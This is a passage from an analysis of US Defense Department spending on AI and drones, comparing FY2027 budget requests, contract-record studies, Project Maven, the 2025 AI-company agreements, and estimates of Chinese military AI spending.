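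The other figure is the total for drones and counter-drone systems, which ExecutiveGov's *Trump’s FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (2026) gives as more than $74 billion and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) rounds to $75 billion. It combines Drone Dominance with drone programs elsewhere in the budget:

| Requested, FY2027 | In Drone Dominance | Elsewhere | Total |
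|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $39.2 billion | $14.8 billion | $54.0 billion |
| Counter-drone systems | $14.4 billion | $6.2 billion | $20.6 billion |
| **Total** | **$53.6 billion** | **$21.0 billion** | **$74.6 billion** |

This matches the $53.6 billion plus another $21 billion that Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, described to reporters. The overview book's summary says the $20.6 billion for counter-drone systems includes $14.4 billion from Drone Dominance, but a later chapter presents the same $20.6 billion as an addition to Drone Dominance and says it also covers uncrewed combat and refueling aircraft. The summary is more likely to be right because it agrees with Hurst's figures.

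The DAWG's request is about 242 times the $225.9 million it received for FY2026, but drone funding as a whole would grow by much less. Most of the FY2026 money for drones was in other programs, and the FY2027 request would put far more of the drone funding under the DAWG. Hurst said the military services would still carry out many of the programs.

The label "autonomous and remotely operated systems" appears in both years, so it allows a fairer comparison. The request under that label rose from $13.4 billion in FY2026 to $54.0 billion in FY2027, about four times as much. Without Drone Dominance, the FY2027 figure is $14.8 billion, an increase of 10 percent. Almost all of the growth therefore depends on the reconciliation request. Drone Dominance is also meant to last several years, so the fourfold increase is not purely a year-over-year change.

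The DAWG's $54.6 billion is in RDT&E, although much of it would pay for equipment and logistics. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who briefed reporters alongside Hurst, defended this by saying that drone technology changes within weeks and the department would not be buying large lots of a single design. That is a reasonable argument for flexibility, but the choice of account also makes AI research spending harder to measure, because treating all RDT&E money as research would include items such as leased warehouses and shipping containers.

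### Whether to count the whole platform

The case for counting entire drones as AI spending is that the software is useless without them. A program that recognizes enemy ships needs an aircraft to carry the camera, a radio to send the results and people to maintain both. Some drones would also be impractical without AI. A large swarm, for example, would need too many pilots if its aircraft could not coordinate among themselves. Counting only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy would give Congress far too low an estimate of what it costs to field such weapons.

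The case against counting whole platforms as AI spending is that most of the money buys things that would cost about the same without AI. Purchases and logistics make up 57 percent of the Drone Dominance request, and counter-drone defenses another 27 percent. If AI ends up in every system, as the department expects, this method would eventually count the entire weapons budget as AI spending. The total would also rise whenever the department bought more aircraft, even if it spent nothing extra on AI.

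A reasonable compromise is to count the whole platform only if the department would not buy it without AI. A swarming drone would count in full, but for a remotely piloted aircraft with software that helps analysts review its video, only the software would count. This rule requires details of each program, and some of those for Drone Dominance are classified. With the public figures, the clearest approach is to report both the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy and the $53.6 billion total, without calling either one the AI budget.

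## What contract records show

Contract records come later than budget requests. When an agency signs a contract or places an order, it reports a short description, the money it has committed (the obligation) and the most the contract could be worth (the ceiling). Researchers' totals for AI contracts range from a few hundred million dollars to $91.8 billion, depending on the years they cover, whether they add up obligations or ceilings, and how they decide that a contract is for AI.

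### The Brookings totals

The largest figures come from a series of Brookings studies. For the latest, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, looked for federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. They compared the results with batches that the series had collected for its 2022 and 2024 studies. The yearly rates in this table come from dividing each total by the length of its period:

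| Batch | Contracts signed | Obligated | Ceilings | Obligated per year | Ceilings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | October 2016 to January 2022 | $261 million | $355 million | $50 million | $68 million |
| 2024 | January 2022 to September 2023 | $675 million | $4.6 billion | $405 million | $2.7 billion |
| 2026 | September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion | $2.9 billion | $36.7 billion |

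These totals cover the whole federal government. The Defense Department signed 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts in the 2026 batch and accounts for $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent, of the contract ceilings.

The $90.7 billion is the total of contract ceilings, the most that agencies could spend, rather than money spent. Across the government, agencies had obligated only 8 percent of the 2026 ceilings, compared with 74 percent in the 2022 batch. Some of the gap will close as agencies place orders on recent contracts. The total could also count some ceilings more than once, because when several companies compete for orders under one shared ceiling, each company's record may list the full amount.

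Contract ceilings can be a poor guide to spending. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024) found 226 contracts capped at $15 million and 25 capped at $30 million, and agencies had obligated no money on any of them. These 251 contracts account for about $4.14 billion of the $4.56 billion in ceilings, or 91 percent. The study suggests that officials set the ceilings at the highest amount they had authority to sign for, so that they could add money later. It interprets the increase in ceilings as a shift from experimenting with AI to putting it into use. Contracts without orders are weak evidence for that, and the 2026 study still describes the government as being in an experimental phase.

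### How fast obligations grew

Obligations rose 966 percent between the 2024 and 2026 batches, to almost 11 times the earlier total. Because the 2026 batch covers a longer period, the yearly rate rose less, about sevenfold.

Even that figure is uncertain, because the 2024 total probably includes older contracts. Larson and colleagues found 489 new contracts across the government but list 657 for Defense alone, which is possible only if the Defense figure includes the 2022 batch. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026), a later article by Denford, Dawson and Desouza of the Brookings team, gives 961 contracts for 2024, which is the sum of the 2022 and 2024 batches. If the $675 million also includes the earlier $261 million, new obligations were $414 million. This would explain why the contract ceilings, excluding the 251 empty contracts, total only about $421 million, which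 is too low for $675 million of obligations but enough for $414 million.

The studies also give different dates. The 2024 study lists its new contracts as covering the year to August 2023, while the 2026 study gives a period of 20 months. Depending on the dates and on whether the $675 million is cumulative, the yearly rate of obligations rose between fourfold and twelvefold. Growth was fast under any of these assumptions, but the published 966 percent is more precise than the data support.

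The June 2026 article also contains a misprint. It says obligations rose 966 percent from $355 million, but $355 million is the 2022 figure for ceilings. The percentage matches the correct figure of $675 million, which appears in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, an article by the same researchers for IBM.

### What a search for "AI" finds and misses

A search for the letters "AI" can pick up company names. In the first study, Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, the only vendors with more than five contracts were AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences. AI Solutions had 69, including 56 with NASA. Those 69 contracts are 15 percent of the 472 that the later studies use as their 2022 batch. AI Signal Research had the highest ceilings of any vendor in that batch, worth more than $50 million, or at least 14 percent of the total.

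Some of these companies' work may have involved AI, but it is unlikely that the country's three busiest AI vendors all have "AI" in their names. False matches probably inflated the 2022 batch. Removing them would lower the starting point and make the later growth look even faster.

For the 2022 batch, the first study reported 663 contracts worth more than $1 billion, but the later studies count only 472, worth $355 million, and don't explain the reduction. Ceilings grew almost thirteenfold by 2024 if measured from $355 million, but less than fivefold if measured from $1 billion.

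A keyword search also misses AI contracts that aren't labeled as AI. In *The U.S. defense and homeland security departments have paid $700 million*, a Fortune analysis of public records, Hays (2024) noted that the Defense Department did not label its main contract for the Maven Smart System as AI. Hays counted roughly $670 million in Defense Department AI contracts, awarded to about 323 companies in two years.

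### Other counts of AI contracts

Govini, a defense software company, sorts awards by technology. It starts with search terms, removes those that produce false matches, classifies the records with machine learning and has experts review the categories. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* used Govini's data to show federal AI spending rising from $1.4 billion in FY2018 to $3.3 billion in FY2023. These totals cover every federal agency, and almost half of the FY2023 money was grants, which fund research rather than purchases.

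Spending totals depend heavily on the search method, even with the same company's data. CSET searched Govini's contract records for explicit mentions of AI or machine learning and found 806 contracts, worth $536 million since 2005. That is about a sixth of Govini's total for FY2022 alone. CSET says its figure is probably too low because it misses purchases in which AI is only one component.

Govini's categories have changed too. In its FY2023 figures, spending on autonomy fell 56 percent and spending on machine learning rose 72 percent, while the total rose only slightly. Govini adjusted its classification that year, so some of these shifts may reflect relabeling. Govini (2020) used an older taxonomy for FY2012 to FY2017 that grouped AI with big data and cloud computing, so its totals cannot be used to extend the series backward.

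The AI Index has since replaced Govini's data with its own analysis of contract texts. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found $831 million in federal AI contracts for 2023, 75 percent of it from Defense, and $5.2 billion for 2013 to 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts obligations only from the point when AI first appears in an award. If the Army adds an AI task to an old software contract, for example, the contract's earlier obligations no longer count. The new total is $4.6 billion for 2013 to 2024, which is lower than the previous edition's even though it covers an extra year and adds other transaction agreements.

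In *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), Deltek, which sells market research to government contractors, reports a higher total, $4.0 billion in Defense AI obligations over those three years. Spending peaked in FY2023, partly because of orders under the Technology Synchronization of Business Operation Services program. The program's name suggests broad information technology work, so Deltek may be counting some contracts in which AI is a small part.

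Converting the Defense figures to yearly averages makes them easier to compare:

| Source | Period | Defense AI contracts per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hays | Two years to October 2024 | $0.3 billion |
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | $0.6 billion |
| Deltek | FY2022 to FY2024 | $1.3 billion |
| Denford and colleagues | September 2023 to March 2026 | About $2.4 billion (estimate) |

The last figure is based on the assumption that Defense's share of federal obligations stayed the same as in the 2024 study. Time reported that share as $557 million of the $675 million, or 83 percent.

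The sources disagree about growth as well. Deltek found that Defense obligations rose only 1 percent between FY2022 and FY2024, while the Brookings data show a severalfold increase. Part of the difference may come from a surge in spending after September 2024, when Deltek's count stops, since the Brookings count continues to March 2026. Officials may also have started using "AI" to describe work they would once have called software or data analysis, which would raise a keyword count without any new spending.

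None of these figures is comparable with Deltek's estimate of AI funding in the FY2025 budget request. *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* estimates $20.9 billion, over 11 times the department's own figure of $1.8 billion, because it includes the full cost of every program that uses AI even in part.

### Project Maven

The department founded Project Maven in 2017 to analyze drone video with AI. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. The Maven Smart System, the project's main software platform, puts data from drones, satellites and other sources on one map, marks possible targets and helps commanders choose a weapon.

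In May 2024 the Army signed a five-year contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System, with a ceiling of $480 million. Palantir was the only bidder. Hays reported that by October 2024 the only order under the contract was for $70 million. GovCon Wire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024) describes a separate five-year contract, worth $99.8 million, that extended access across the military services.

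In May 2025 the department raised the ceiling on the main contract by $795 million, to $1.275 billion. Officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that they expected much more demand from military users over the next four years.

By September 2025 the department had obligated $292.7 million, or 23 percent of the new ceiling, according to HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records. (The same page lists $328.9 million, which appears to be the full value of the orders placed.) If obligations continued at the same pace, about $220 million a year, they would pass the original $480 million ceiling in mid-2026 and reach about $1.1 billion by the end of the contract in 2029, so the higher ceiling was a reasonable forecast for Maven.

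Spending on the Maven Smart System should become easier to follow in the budget. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, an approved acquisition program that appears in the Pentagon's budget. The FY2027 request gives only a combined figure of $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network.

### The 2025 awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

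The agreements that the department's central AI office announced in July 2025 have used far less of their ceilings. They are with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and each has a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The companies were to build prototypes, including AI agents that carry out multistep tasks.

OpenAI had received its agreement in June. The department obligated just under $2 million at signing, or 1 percent of the ceiling (Breaking Defense, 2025). HigherGov's March 2026 record still shows $2.0 million obligated, although the department had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. OpenAI signed a smaller agreement with US Cyber Command in October 2025 for training on an AI platform. HigherGov shows the full $3.5 million for that agreement as already obligated.

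Anthropic's agreement also began with an obligation of $1,999,998, according to HigherGov. An agreement with AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company, reported in EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025), began with the same amount. The agreement's date and terms suggest that AIQ Phase signed on behalf of xAI or Google. If the fourth agreement followed the same pattern, the department committed about $8 million of the advertised $800 million at the start.

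Anthropic's agreement ended in a dispute over how the department could use Claude, the company's AI model. During renegotiations in early 2026, the department wanted terms allowing "any lawful use," but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department then labeled the company a supply chain risk, which requires Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from products they use in their military work, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results as of spring 2026, according to CSIS.

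Fortune (2026) reported that the department had cancelled Anthropic's "$200 million contract", a figure that refers to the contract's ceiling. The last record before the dispute, from August 2025, shows that the department had obligated about $2 million, so the company mostly lost the chance of future orders.

The other three companies kept working with the department. OpenAI and Google agreed to provide their models on classified networks, according to CSIS, and xAI reached a similar deal for its Grok chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. Money for that work may not appear under the 2025 agreements. The department can also pay for a company's models indirectly. The Maven Smart System used Claude through Palantir's software, so any payment for Claude would be part of Palantir's contract. The $2 million figures cover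 only what the department committed under each agreement, and its total spending on the companies' models could be much higher.

### Comparison with China

The best-known estimate of Chinese military spending on AI also comes from contract records. In the 2021 report *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET estimated that China's People's Liberation Army spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. CSET judged that the United States was spending roughly the same amount.

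The estimate is now five years old, and Chinese spending has probably changed a great deal since. It probably also misses secret purchases and work the military does itself. A dollar also buys more engineering labor in China, so the two countries would not get the same results from the same spending.

Comparing the $1.6 billion in Chinese purchases with a US budget request adds another problem, because Congress may never provide the money requested. The result depends almost entirely on which US figure the analyst picks. The FY2024 AI request of $1.8 billion makes the two countries look about equal. The FY2026 autonomy request of $13.4 billion gives the United States a lead of about 8 to 1, and the FY2027 request for AI and joint command and control a lead of about 37 to 1. With the AI Index's figure for Defense contracts in 2024, about $600 million, China appears to spend almost three times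 as much as the United States. A fair comparison would apply one definition of AI to both countries' purchases in the same year and adjust for prices.
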